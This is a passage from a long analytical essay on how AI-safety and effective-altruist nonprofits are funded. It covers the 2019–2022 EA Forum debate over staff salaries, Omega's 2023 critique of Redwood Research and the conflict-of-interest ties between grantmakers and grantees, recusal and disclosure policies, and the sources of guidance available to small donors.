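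By 2019 the committee was considering how much more money each organisation could use, an amount that falls when somebody else gives. Outsiders couldn't tell how strongly this affected the votes. Donors to MIRI's appeal at the end of 2019 couldn't know that a $7.7 million grant would follow within months, and some might have given elsewhere had they known. The chance of further funding can also fall suddenly, as it did for organisations that relied on FTX.

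One objection to Larks's second case comes from his own record. In December 2016 he called the logical induction paper very impressive and listed it among the most valuable work of the year, when Open Philanthropy had declined to fund MIRI more fully. Ten months later Open Philanthropy increased its support, largely because one expert thought highly of the same result. This shows that a careful outsider could reach a favourable view before a large funder did, though it doesn't prove either of them right about the result's value for AI safety, and the funder's advisers remained divided.

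A gift to an organisation that the funder has turned down also stays there in full. It does more good on average than the funder's next choice if the donor has more than a one in three chance of being right, assuming the gift does three times as much good per dollar when the donor is right and none when the donor is wrong. Most people who disagree with a team of specialists probably don't have that good a chance, but someone who has read the work closely might.

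A small donor has the clearest advantage in Larks's third case, because nobody else is likely to fill the gap and a donor who knows the founders may have better information than any published review. The donor still has to judge the organisation well, and the friendship that provides this information is also the kind of tie Larks had warned reviewers about in 2016.

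## How much should effective-altruist nonprofits pay? The debate of 2019–2022

Open Philanthropy gave no opinion on how high salaries should be when it made its 2017 grant to MIRI. Over the next few years, members of the EA movement argued, mostly on the EA Forum, about what EA nonprofits in general should pay. Many of the participants worked for or ran such nonprofits, so they had a stake in the answer.

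Pay became a question for the whole movement because it had more money. According to *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, a 2022 EA Forum post, salaries had stayed down in earlier years because organisations had too little money to outbid each other and members expected people in nonprofit jobs to make sacrifices. By 2022 Open Philanthropy was giving away roughly $500 million a year and FTX was financing a large fund of its own, so only the expectation of sacrifice still held pay down.

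Employers had also been saying since about 2015 that they couldn't find the right people. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice charity, called an organisation "talent constrained" if a suitable person would usually do more for it by working there than by taking a better-paid job and donating. In 2019 an EA Forum contributor who had studied economics objected that this definition ignored the salary on offer, and proposed calling an organisation talent constrained only if it offered competitive pay and still couldn't find the people it needed. By that standard, a charity that can't fill a job at half the market rate may just be short of money.

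### Who turns down low pay

The 2019 contributor expected low pay to put off experienced people most, because they can usually earn more elsewhere and are more likely to have children and mortgages. Young people may also get more out of the status and company that come with working for the cause. Consistent with this, the movement's leaders said in a 2018 survey that they lacked people with experience in management, operations, government and AI, while young applicants with excellent degrees struggled to get any job. But the contributor accepted that the movement's mostly young membership explained much of this imbalance.

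The contributor quoted a 2013 talk by the fundraiser Dan Pallotta to show how much pay people give up to work for charities. Pallotta said that the median Stanford business graduate earned $400,000 at 38, while the average head of a hunger charity earned $84,000. The comparison is weak because most people who run hunger charities presumably couldn't earn $400,000 elsewhere.

Low pay also favours people with private means, because someone with student loans or ageing parents to support may be unable to accept it however much they care. A former manager at a US nonprofit with about 130 staff recalled that entry-level jobs there paid $35,000, and that many employees had first worked for it as unpaid interns. They came disproportionately from comfortable backgrounds. Some colleagues judged each other's commitment by hardship, dismissing one person as a hobbyist because of a spouse's income and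 admiring another whose electricity had just been cut off.

People with no better offer will accept low pay too. One applicant asked on the EA Forum, *Should I tell EA orgs I'll work for much less than advertised?* The applicant had done work that paid about $100,000 and was willing to do it for less than $15,000. They thought this might be a strong sign of commitment, but they had also been out of work for about ten months and badly wanted something to do. An employer couldn't have told from the offer whether commitment or the need for work mattered more.

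### What a raise costs and what it buys

The 2019 contributor suggested a compromise for jobs whose skills companies also want. If good candidates could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit and $150,000 at a company, the charity might offer about $100,000. This would be well above other nonprofits' pay and might attract people undecided between the two sectors, though they would still earn $50,000 a year less than at a company.

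Hiring someone at $100,000 could cost a charity much more than that salary. In a 2017 survey of EA leaders, about a third of respondents worried that paying a new person more would mean raising everyone else's pay to avoid resentment. If the charity already had ten people in similar jobs at $75,000 and had to raise them all to $100,000, the hire would add $350,000 a year to its costs.

Another argument against raises, which one commenter had often heard, is that they attract few extra applicants when pay stays below the market rate. Some people want to work for a particular organisation so much that 60% of the market rate attracts them about as well as 90%. The 2019 contributor agreed that such people existed, but thought many others could consider the job only at 90%. If there are enough excellent candidates in the first group, a raise mostly goes to people who would have come anyway.

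In 2022 another writer defended substantial pay in a series of posts, arguing that the gains in recruitment and motivation would outweigh the cost, especially now that the movement had more money. The writer also wanted pay to vary more, so that the most useful jobs would attract people away from less useful ones.

How good this argument is depends mainly on how much the work is worth. Suppose that a job produces *k* times its salary in value. Raising the salary by a fraction *r* is worthwhile if it improves the work by more than *r*/*k*. For a 50% raise, the break-even points are:

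| Value of the work | Improvement needed to justify a 50% raise |
| --- | --- |
| Equal to the salary | 50% |
| 5 times the salary | 10% |
| 20 times the salary | 2.5% |

Supporters of higher pay often had something like the last row in mind. One of them wrote that the difference between a high and a low salary was only 1–2% of the value of their work. But nobody can observe *k* for most of these jobs, so anyone can justify almost any raise by guessing generously at the value of the work. The same problem made the 2011 argument over Yudkowsky's salary impossible to settle.

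A critic who ran a small charity pointed out that it couldn't base salaries on estimated impact. A job might be worth £1 million to the world, but the charity's entire budget was less than £250,000 a year. The writer replied that funders should consider the value of the work when they set the budget. This answer works for an organisation whose large funder agrees about the value, but for few others.

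The critic also found it odd that very capable altruists would refuse an important job unless it paid $150,000, and suspected that higher pay at one EA organisation mainly drew good candidates away from others. A supporter of higher pay argued that even committed people might care about money because it can buy time, for example through meal deliveries or a flat near the office, and because savings make it easier to take risks. The supporter added that low pay can be a sign that large funders don't think much of an organisation. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show that higher pay brings in new people. The 2022 series acknowledges that its evidence on this is only anecdotal and calls for economists to study it.

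### The case for moderate pay

The most careful argument for restraint also appeared on the EA Forum in 2022. Its writer later clarified that it argued for moderate pay, not low pay. The writer worried about organisations regularly paying more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate, but had no objection to salaries of around $80,000 and thought that people with dependants should get enough to support them.

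The writer feared that high salaries would gradually change what the organisations did, because better pay would attract more people who cared less about doing good. In a small organisation, nearly everyone makes decisions that affect its direction. A researcher who cared less about doing good might choose the most interesting question over the most useful one, and an operations manager might hire people with motives like their own until they were the majority. The writer had seen a milder version of this, when two people who didn't share a group's aims seriously disrupted the work of ten.

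For salaries above a moderate level, the writer suggested paying a share of the market rate that falls as the rate rises. The share might be 80% for ordinary jobs but 60% for someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere, giving a salary of $120,000. Someone who could earn $500,000 would not get the $400,000 that a flat 80% would give.

The writer allowed for exceptions, such as the head of a funder that distributes $500 million a year. Raising that person's pay from $400,000 to $4 million would cost $3.6 million, but the gain would be worth $5 million if it made the grants 1% more effective. The writer worried, though, that people would use the same reasoning to justify huge salaries for everyone at organisations working on existential risk, since even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth an enormous amount on paper. Karnofsky had a similar concern about the Singularity Institute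 in 2010, when arguments from high stakes seemed to support a charity regardless of who worked there.

High pay could also put off some of the most altruistic candidates. Someone trying to make the biggest difference may assume that a well-paid job will attract good applicants anyway, and apply instead for a worse-paid one that might otherwise go unfilled. A commenter on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* described thinking this way, but admitted that it might be a rationalisation of past choices.

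Others worried more about the movement's reputation. One forum member noticed organisations advertising entry-level jobs at salaries that other nonprofits paid their chief executives, and feared that the organisations would end up paying much more for the same work. Even the writer whose series favoured substantial pay was ambivalent about its effect on the movement's reputation.

### Whether lower pay selects for commitment

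Both sides agreed that EA organisations needed people who shared their aims, but they disagreed about whether accepting lower pay was good evidence that someone did. One objection was that sharing the aims involves more than generosity. The psychologist Lucius Caviola led research on the general public that distinguished willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, from concern to help as effectively as possible. The correlation between the two was about 0.24, so either trait accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

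If so, a person who accepts a low salary out of generosity may still choose ineffective projects. But another researcher pointed out that 0.24 is a fairly large correlation for personality psychology. Caviola's team had also chosen the questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have distorted the correlation in either direction. The subjects were members of the public, and the correlation may differ among people who apply for EA jobs.

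Another EA Forum post, *Demandingness and Time/Money Tradeoffs are Orthogonal*, objected that the case for frugality conflated two questions, since a movement can ask a great deal of its members and still spend money freely to save their time. An organisation that wants hard-working, dedicated staff could therefore look for those qualities directly, for instance by asking candidates how they would choose between projects. The writer who had argued for restraint doubted that interviewers could reliably tell a very committed candidate from a slightly less committed one, particularly once candidates had learned what to say.

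The best evidence in the discussion came from Zambia, where the economist Nava Ashraf and three colleagues ran an experiment during a national recruitment drive for health workers. In some places the recruiters emphasised career opportunities. As the restraint writer would have predicted, the less talented applicants this attracted were less motivated to help others. But the most talented applicants it attracted were just as motivated as the others, probably because people with good alternatives wouldn't apply for a rural health job unless they cared about it. The recruiters hired these people, who did more work than other recruits and got more patients to use the clinics. Child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

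The result counts against a simple version of the case for pay restraint, but it doesn't settle what a research nonprofit should pay. The experiment offered career prospects, not higher salaries, and the benefit depended on recruiters recognising talent. An employer who chose at random from the larger pool might have ended up with less committed staff. Good health workers are probably also easier to identify than good researchers on an unsolved problem.

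### Organisations that bid against each other

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* made a different case for restraint that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. EA organisations want many of the same people, and each can hire more of them by outbidding the others, but if all of them raise their offers, they end up with roughly the same staff at a higher cost. Some employees would also accept less than the market rate because the work is meaningful and brings them status and friends in the movement. On this view, even paying the market rate is wasteful.

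According to the post, the organisations with the most money would gain at the expense of new ones, for whom a single good hire can matter a lot. Better-funded causes would also attract more people, who would be tempted to convince themselves that the best-paid work was also the most important. One forum member added that established organisations could price out rivals with new ideas, which would make it harder to criticise the movement.

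Bidding for staff wastes less money if higher pay also attracts people from outside the movement or moves people to jobs where they are more useful. Several commenters thought it did both. One called high pay a hard-to-fake sign that funders value a job. Another answered that it could just as well be a sign of careless management, or of internal problems that make hiring hard.

In a movement with only one or two large funders, pay partly reflects value, but it mostly reflects what those funders believe. A defender of competition argued that employers who lose out should persuade donors that they deserve more money or accept hiring fewer people. A critic answered that the movement was more like a market in which one or two firms buy over 90% of the goods. The defender's advice is reasonable where there are many independent donors, but it is less helpful to an organisation that has already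 failed to persuade the only two funders who might pay for its work.

The post favoured having grantmakers agree on a formula for salaries. Several readers objected that this would break antitrust law, which applies to nonprofits too. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety explained that US courts would very likely treat such an agreement as illegal regardless of its effect on the market. A funder might take less risk by setting a salary limit as a condition of its own grants.

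### Which employers to compare with

A commenter on the post listed eight ways to set a salary, including by what the employee needs, what the organisation can afford, what a replacement would cost, and how much good the job does. The commenter thought these methods could produce figures anywhere from $40,000 to $400,000, so people who agreed about the facts could still disagree widely about pay.

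In a 2022 Twitter poll, one participant in the debate asked whether EA charities should be more like for-profits or more like other nonprofits. Of the respondents who considered themselves effective altruists, 71% chose for-profits, as did 59% of a smaller group of other respondents. The participant warned that the poll wasn't representative. The question also didn't mention pay, so some respondents may have been thinking of efficiency or ambition.

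In the discussion under *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid*, its author gave the example of an EA office in New York that had advertised for a manager at $85,000 to $100,000. Glassdoor, a website where employees report their pay, put the usual salary for office managers in the city at about $55,000, so the EA job paid 55% to 82% more.

A reader replied that an office manager at Google earned $85,000, that setting up a new office single-handedly was probably a difficult form of the job, and that the movement had been short of operations staff for more than five years. The advertised salary might have been sensible for these reasons, but they don't prove that it was. One advertisement also can't show that EA organisations overpay in general.

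The writer arguing for restraint also noted that 80,000 Hours had offered £58,400 for an operations specialist with a year's experience, while a friend of the writer's had earned between £40,000 and £50,000 managing projects at a London law firm. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, paid research assistants £52,000, which seemed high to the writer compared with university pay. One of its staff replied that universities pay notoriously badly.

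Someone with experience of hiring for EA organisations objected that all these comparisons used the usual pay for a job title, when the people those organisations wanted for operations roles often had offers from technology companies or consultancies. Such people were taking a pay cut even at a salary that looked generous for an office manager. The writer who had argued for restraint accepted this for some people, but knew a fair number of young people in Britain for whom an EA job was about the best-paid option available. Each could be right about different candidates, and an organisation could check by asking candidates about their other offers.

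Technical AI researchers are a clearer case. The overpaid-jobs post agreed that they could earn more outside the movement. Competition with technology companies also helps explain why pay varied so much between causes. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI-safety nonprofit, advertised several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000, when an evaluator of animal charities had only just raised its director's pay to about $94,000. In 2026 AI Digest advertised a research scientist job on the EA *Opportunities Board* at $150,000 to $350,000.

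*Considerations on Compensation* went further and argued for paying software engineers what the biggest technology companies pay. Most engineers have never heard of effective altruism, but they notice which employers match those companies. A very high salary could therefore advertise the organisation to people who would care about its mission if they knew about it. The writer who argued for restraint feared attracting strangers in this way, so an organisation that tried it would have to be good at judging applicants' motives.

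Operations jobs are harder to assess because the category is broad. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI-safety researchers, reported that MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for operations jobs. Kidd thought many such jobs, for instance in finance or human resources, don't require a deep commitment to the mission. An organisation can recruit for these jobs from the ordinary labour market, and it has little reason to pay more than other employers.

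A 2% hiring rate doesn't show that the pay is too high, though, because few of the applicants may be qualified. A 2026 review of hiring in AI safety found that general operations jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior managers who also understand the field were especially scarce. If only one of fifty applicants could do the job, lower pay might lose that person, but if twenty could, the organisation could probably offer less next time.

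### How a donor should count forgone pay

The debate continued after 2022, partly because pay affects how effective a charity looks. A later EA Forum post, *Salary sacrifices are donations*, proposed that charities calculate their costs as if they paid everyone the market rate, and treat the difference as a gift from the staff. A commenter worked out that if a charity saves a life for €3,000 and its employees gave up €100 in pay to do it, the true cost is €3,100, of which the staff contributed about 3%.

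The difference can be much bigger in a small organisation. Another commenter imagined a charity with a budget of $300,000 to $500,000, whose two founders paid themselves $30,000 to $40,000 each when their market rate was $80,000 to $100,000. This would save the charity $80,000 to $140,000 a year and make it look much more cost-effective than a rival that did the same work but paid normal salaries. Larks's method of comparing an organisation's papers with its budget has this weakness, since it would favour any group whose researchers accepted lower pay.

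A donor has no reason to correct for this if the founders will keep accepting low pay, because an extra donation then buys more work from their charity. The market rate matters more if the charity plans to grow, because it will probably have to pay its next ten employees something closer to normal salaries.

One donor who commented on the post trusted organisations more when staff accepted low pay because they believed in the cause. The donor was uninspired to learn that the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism earned $227,461. Someone replied that an equivalent job in industry would pay at least double. If that is right, the officer was giving up at least $227,000 a year, several times as much as either of the imaginary founders. A donor who looked only at salaries would still have thought the founders more generous.

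Another reader defended lower pay because it would let EA organisations hire more of the many members who wanted to work for them. A third proposed paying whichever salary produced the most good per euro. In this reader's example, a €200 salary attracts someone who produces 100 units of impact, €300 attracts someone who produces 200, and €400 attracts someone who produces 210, so the reader would pay €300. That is right if the charity could produce more than ten units of impact by spending the other €100 elsewhere, as it usually could.

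### What anyone has measured

Most of the disputed claims are factual and could be checked. In 2019 the contributor who had studied economics proposed that the regular survey of EA employers ask how their pay compared with what staff could earn at companies, other nonprofits and other EA organisations. Three years later, *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* was still calling for an anonymous survey of the offers people accepted and the lowest pay they would have taken.

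*Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) compiles the pay that AI-safety and EA nonprofits reported on Form 990 from 2019 to 2023. The most common figure in 2023 was about $178,000. Pay for equivalent jobs differed between organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, and Kidd suspected that differences in funding were the main reason. This fits the claim that salaries depend on which organisations have money, but it doesn't show whether better-paid staff do better work.

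The figures also cover only some of each organisation's best-paid staff, because Form 990 doesn't list the rest. Kidd noted that most people earning under $100,000 are missing and thought this made little difference to the medians, but many people who earn more than that are missing too. The typical employee therefore probably earned less than $178,000. Someone answering *What is the average salary of someone at an EA-aligned organization?* on the EA Forum got a median of only $38,559 from the movement's own member survey, but warned that pay varied a lot and that the survey had probably missed some organisations.

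Animal-welfare groups have studied pay more systematically. Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed EA and animal charities about how they set salaries. Faunalytics' *Creating A More Equitable Movement* collected data on pay by job level from US farmed-animal groups. In groups with more than $1 million in revenue, median pay ranged from $67,250 for staff who managed nobody to $128,000 for executive directors. In smaller groups, it was around $70,000 at every level. A similar survey of AI-safety nonprofits would be feasible and would cover the junior staff whom tax returns omit.

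Researchers have also studied whether higher pay helps employers recruit and keep staff, though mostly at other kinds of organisation. Animal Advocacy Careers' *A brief overview of recruitment and retention research* covered 52 pieces of academic research and concluded that higher salaries probably help but may not be worth the cost. Its reviewers had expected pay to matter more. Better interviews and more support for new staff looked more promising. This is mild evidence for restraint on pay, but it may not apply to AI researchers, whose outside offers can be several times what a nonprofit pays.

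An AI-safety nonprofit could test how pay affects its own recruitment by advertising similar jobs at two different salaries and having assessors compare the applicants without knowing which advertisement each had answered. That would show whether the higher salary brought in stronger candidates and whether they seemed less committed, but not whether they went on to do more good, because AI-safety research has no measurable outcome equivalent to child malnutrition, which the researchers in Zambia could measure.

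## Funders with close ties to those they fund: the 2023 critiques

An AI-safety nonprofit's salaries depend mostly on grants from a few large funders, and the field is so small that the people who decide on grants often know the people who apply. They have worked in the same offices, shared houses and sat on each other's boards. In rules for their own conflicts of interest, moderators of the EA Forum (2025) called the community "fairly densely connected" and expected that a moderator would often have some link to the people in a dispute.

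Karnofsky defended close ties in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. If he had asked his friends not to advise Open Philanthropy or seek its money, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. He also expected a few grants to account for most of the good it did, so a rule that excluded one of them could do a lot of harm. He accepted that close ties greatly raised the risk of biased judgement, and tried to reduce that risk partly by consulting staff who had no such ties.

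The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA fund, had the same problem, as one of its members explained in 2020 in *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy. For most applications, only one or two members knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. Members worked part-time, and the whole group could spend no more than about an hour on each grant.

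A critic in the forum discussion *Criticism thread: What things should OpenPhil improve on* thought that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers faced a problem nobody knew how to solve and ended up trusting only people very close to them. The critic blamed the community's conflict-of-interest norms and the concentration of money in one funder, not any individual.

### Omega's critique of Redwood Research

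In spring 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega made a similar argument about Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that does technical AI-safety research. The group included two AI-safety researchers and others who knew the Bay Area community well. They planned to review organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, but left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised them. They spent at least 50 hours on the Redwood post and showed Redwood a draft.

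The critics considered how experienced Redwood's researchers were, whether it shared results with the field, what it had produced for the money, and how it treated its staff. They had read the published papers, and some of their reviewers had seen unpublished work. Their claims about management came from conversations with current and former staff, and with people who had spent time at Constellation, an office Redwood ran for several AI-safety and effective altruism organisations.

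Redwood had received just over $21 million. Open Philanthropy gave $20 million of this in two equal grants, in 2021 and 2022, and a fund backed by Tallinn gave $1.27 million. FTX's fund had awarded another $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant, Redwood had little track record beyond its founders' reputations.

Omega alleged these ties between the two organisations, without naming the people:

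- Two of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, a relationship with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker.
- A Redwood board member was married to a different Open Philanthropy grantmaker.
- Another member of the four-person board was a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.
- Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

Omega suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest "might be partly responsible" for such a young organisation receiving so much money. The ties gave Open Philanthropy's staff a reason to be generous, but they don't show that it would have given less without them. Showing that would take a comparison with similar organisations that had no ties, or a record of who approved the grants.

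Omega's closest attempt at a comparison was with CHAI, the Berkeley centre, which received about $3 million a year. Omega put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that and judged that Redwood's output wasn't 3.5 times better. But Redwood's funding included money for Constellation, about a third of the total. Without it, Redwood received roughly $7 million a year, a little over twice as much as CHAI.

Omega estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 at Redwood, $200,000 to $500,000 at a company, and $40,000 to $50,000 at a university. When a reader asked how university pay could be so low, Omega explained that the figure was for PhD students, so it is a poor guide to what a university would have to pay an experienced engineer.

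Outside endorsements of Redwood were less independent than they looked. Christiano, who praised it when it launched, had proposed one of its first projects and sat on its board by 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who called its team experienced and competent, worked for Open Philanthropy. Soares considered it one of the best places for its kind of research, and Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had spent two years at MIRI. All three knew the subject and may well have been right, but a donor who counted them as three independent opinions would have been overconfident.

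### The replies

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed with much of the critique. He thought his worst mistake was hiring too quickly, which strained inexperienced managers and gave some staff an unexpectedly bad time. He disagreed about which of Redwood's results mattered most, and said the team had read the earlier research that Omega accused it of overlooking.

Thomas also wrote that Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him several times about growing too fast. This is some evidence for the value of close ties, because a distant funder might not have noticed. But Open Philanthropy still gave Redwood $20 million over the two years, and a funder that sees a grantee growing too fast can also give it less. Omega proposed that young organisations start with smaller grants and build up a record, but conceded that rapid growth had looked more sensible before FTX collapsed, when many people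 thought the field had more money than it could use.

Thomas didn't address the alleged conflicts. One reader asked who the people were, whether their relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced the decision. Another commenter defended the board seat, pointing out that investors often sit on the boards of companies they fund, and that people had criticised FTX's investors for not doing so.

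Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, since it is easy to call a failure predictable afterwards. But he also thought Open Philanthropy was biased against academics and had failed to fund several he considered obvious choices. Neel Nanda, an AI-safety researcher whose work Omega had compared favourably with Redwood's, doubted that the money would have gone to other groups if Redwood hadn't existed, because Open Philanthropy was short of staff time rather than money. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had taken up staff time too.

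An Open Philanthropy employee who had recently taken over much of its grantmaking in technical AI safety replied that nobody had decided against the academics. Steinhardt had sent a list of their names in late 2022, when the employee was working full-time on applications from groups that had lost FTX money. The employee admitted being too slow to contact some of them and planned to speak to several over the next few months. If this is typical, familiarity can skew grants without anybody favouring a friend, because a busy grantmaker deals first with the people already in touch.

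Readers also corrected the critique. Omega had called Redwood the most heavily funded nonprofit lab, but one reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was larger. Thomas objected to readers judging the research against the full $20 million, and Omega recommended using $14 million instead. Some Omega members raised their opinion of Shlegeris after Steinhardt rated him as highly as a research scientist at a top university. After Larks complained that one claim was too vague to mean anything, Omega rewrote it. The claim was that people felt pressure to defer or act a certain way at Constellation.

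### Conflicts of interest among the critics

Omega had warned readers not to assume that its members were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Another forum member objected that readers ought to know what the biases and possible gains were, and that someone acting in bad faith would behave much as Omega had. The objector, who was also anonymous, said they didn't work for or fund Redwood or the AI companies Conjecture and Anthropic, and had no close friends at any of them. They suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations privately check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and personal ties.

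This was a reasonable request. In its replies, Omega named two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, and two academics' research groups that it thought could use much more money. An Omega member who worked for any of these groups would have stood to gain if Open Philanthropy had cut Redwood's funding. Nothing suggests that any member did work for one, but readers had no way to check.

Omega's members stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be professionally unwise. They gave no example of a critic losing a grant or a job, but the fear is understandable when one funder supports most of the possible employers. A grantmaker could hurt a critic's next application without meaning to, just by feeling slightly less enthusiastic about it, and the applicant would never find out. One reader commented that if people needed throwaway accounts even to criticise an anonymous group,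 the fear must be stronger than expected.

Anonymity does little harm where readers can check a claim. Anyone could look up the grants and the papers, and commenters soon found mistakes. Readers had to trust Omega much more on unpublished research and the treatment of staff, although Thomas's reply and a comment from a former employee partly supported its account of how staff were treated. A panel could have confirmed that Omega had spoken to former staff and kept their names private. But the field is so small that the panel's members would probably know the critics, the organisation or both.

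No organisation was responsible for regularly evaluating AI-safety groups, so critiques like this depended on volunteers. Omega later criticised Conjecture. A forum member who strongly disagreed with both critiques still offered to help with future ones because, after FTX collapsed, he wanted more people to scrutinise the field's organisations.

### What recusal costs

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft required members to recuse themselves, taking no part in the decision, only when an applicant was a partner, a recent former partner or close family. Members had to disclose publicly if they were housemates or close friends with an applicant, but they could still vote. Ordinary friendships required neither disclosure nor recusal. One reader of *Request for Feedback* thought the draft much too lax and wanted close friends and active collaborators to recuse themselves as well.

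The member who had drafted it replied that a recused expert usually stops arguing for the grant, leaving nobody who knows enough to make the case. Recusal would also penalize applicants for having worked with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know promising projects. Several readers answered that the expert could still supply information while others voted. The drafter feared that the others would simply trust the expert, so the conflict would remain but be harder to see.

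In a hypothetical case, twenty applicants each ask a fund for $100,000, and the fund's only expert is friends with them all. Ten of the projects would each do $200,000 worth of good, and the other ten would do none.

| Who decides | Good projects funded | Poor projects funded | Good done minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The expert, without bias | 8 | 2 | $600,000 |
| The expert, favouring friends | 10 | 6 | $400,000 |
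| Colleagues who know nothing and pick ten at random | 5 | 5 | $0 |
| Colleagues who learn a little from the expert | 7 | 3 | $400,000 |

A biased expert does much better than colleagues who are guessing, but no better than colleagues who can learn enough to pick seven good projects out of ten. The drafter thought the fund had too little time to learn that much, but this is a weaker justification for a large funder with full-time staff. The example also leaves out good applicants whom nobody at the fund knows, such as the academics on Steinhardt's list, and favouritism probably harms them the most.

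Recusal matters less when several people can each direct money separately. A former adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for grants, described how it worked in an earlier round. The fund's advisers, called recommenders, voted on which conflicts counted. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but had to stay out of discussions and couldn't fund it. The organisation could still get money, because it needed only one enthusiastic recommender, not a majority.

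MIRI's leaders have since advised the same fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, among the six recommenders on its main track. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, but only $46,000 came from that track, and the rest came from a separate track with three different recommenders. If the earlier rule still applied, neither Soares nor Bourgon could have directed money to MIRI, but the announcement doesn't explain how the fund handled the conflict. Even with that rule, they would still have been judging organisations that compete with MIRI for donations.

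### Disclosure and outside reviewers

Disclosing close ties lets the expert stay involved, but with some loss of privacy. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft said they trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because it had stopped publishing such ties by default. The reader compared Open Philanthropy to a private company that answers to a few owners, and compared a fund that takes the public's money to a listed company, which owes investors much more information.

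*COI policies for grantmakers*, a guide written in July 2023 as part of a project on reforms in EA, suggests that grantmakers could protect privacy by saying only that a conflict exists, or by classifying it as moderate, such as sharing a house, or high, such as a current romance. The guide recommends letting people with conflicts share what they know without voting. It also advises grantmakers not to date the people they fund, and to tell applicants with whom they have a serious conflict that someone else will decide on future grants.

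Outside reviewers avoid both problems if a funder can find people who are competent and unconnected. Open Philanthropy used them for its first grant to MIRI, but repeating such a long review for every grant would be hard.

The Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how the company, which helps make the fund's grants, asked nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, mainly to identify ones that might do harm. It invited groups that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. Four of the nine, including CHAI and FAR.AI, agreed to be named. Their opinions aren't binding, and the company shares only the totals with the fund's recommenders. Confidentiality makes it safer to oppose a powerful organisation's project, but also safer to oppose a rival's. The company and the funders see who gave which answer, so they could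 notice if an organisation repeatedly opposed its rivals, but applicants and other donors couldn't.

An organisation can also refuse money from a funder it has close ties to. According to one LessWrong commenter, METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants to limit conflicts of interest. But there are so few other funders that refusing one mostly shifts the problem to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had been a recommender for the fund in an earlier round.

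### The funders' rules now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, requires its grant investigators to list family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial ties that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Its legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The 2025 summary of Open Philanthropy's policy had nearly the same rules but no section on boards. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a board member's duty of loyalty to the charity can conflict with their job at the funder. It suggests attending as an observer or giving detailed feedback instead.

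EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, lets managers with a serious conflict of interest give their opinion as informal referees. If nobody else can evaluate an application, EA Funds tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that would also lead to a poor decision, it prefers an evaluation by a conflicted manager to none, after senior staff have discussed the case.

Under Coefficient Giving's present rules, an investigator with the personal ties Omega alleged would have to disclose them and might have to hand over the case. The funder would also discourage its chief executive from joining Redwood's board. But the public summary doesn't provide for disclosure outside the organisation, so a small donor deciding whether to follow the grant would know no more than in 2023. Coefficient Giving could publish the guide's moderate or high label with each grant and say whether an independent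 reviewer had agreed. Donors would then know how far to rely on its judgement, and nobody would have to be named.

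## Guides for small donors, 2023–2026

A donor with $5,000 to give has no legal team or independent reviewers. In global health, such a donor can follow GiveWell's recommendations. In 2023, a user asked on the EA Forum why longtermist projects, which aim to improve the very long-term future, had no similar evaluator. Commenters suggested that an evaluator would be expensive, that few donors might use it, and that the projects are hard to compare.

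An evaluator that cost $500,000 a year and made the gifts it guided 10% more effective would have to guide $5 million a year just to cover its cost. That is a lot to expect from small donors in a field where a few large funders supply most of the money. Comparing nonprofits would also be slow, as Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI had shown.

Staff are scarce as well. One grantmaker said in an online discussion that very few capable people want to assess grants full-time, though many will do it for about ten hours a week. If vetting a candidate takes 40 hours, that is 2% of a full-timer's working year but 8% of a ten-hour-a-week adviser's, and part-timers also tend to leave sooner. Somebody suggested hiring experienced staff from ordinary foundations to check budgets and targets, and using part-time advisers for the technical questions. An evaluator could try this too, but it would need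 the same advisers.

After Larks gave up his yearly reviews, donors who publish their own reasoning filled part of the gap.

### Two donors' methods

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) after his second round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had struggled to find enough good applications in his first round, in 2021. Three years later there were more than twice as many, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. A third round led to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), which also covers groups that never applied to the fund.

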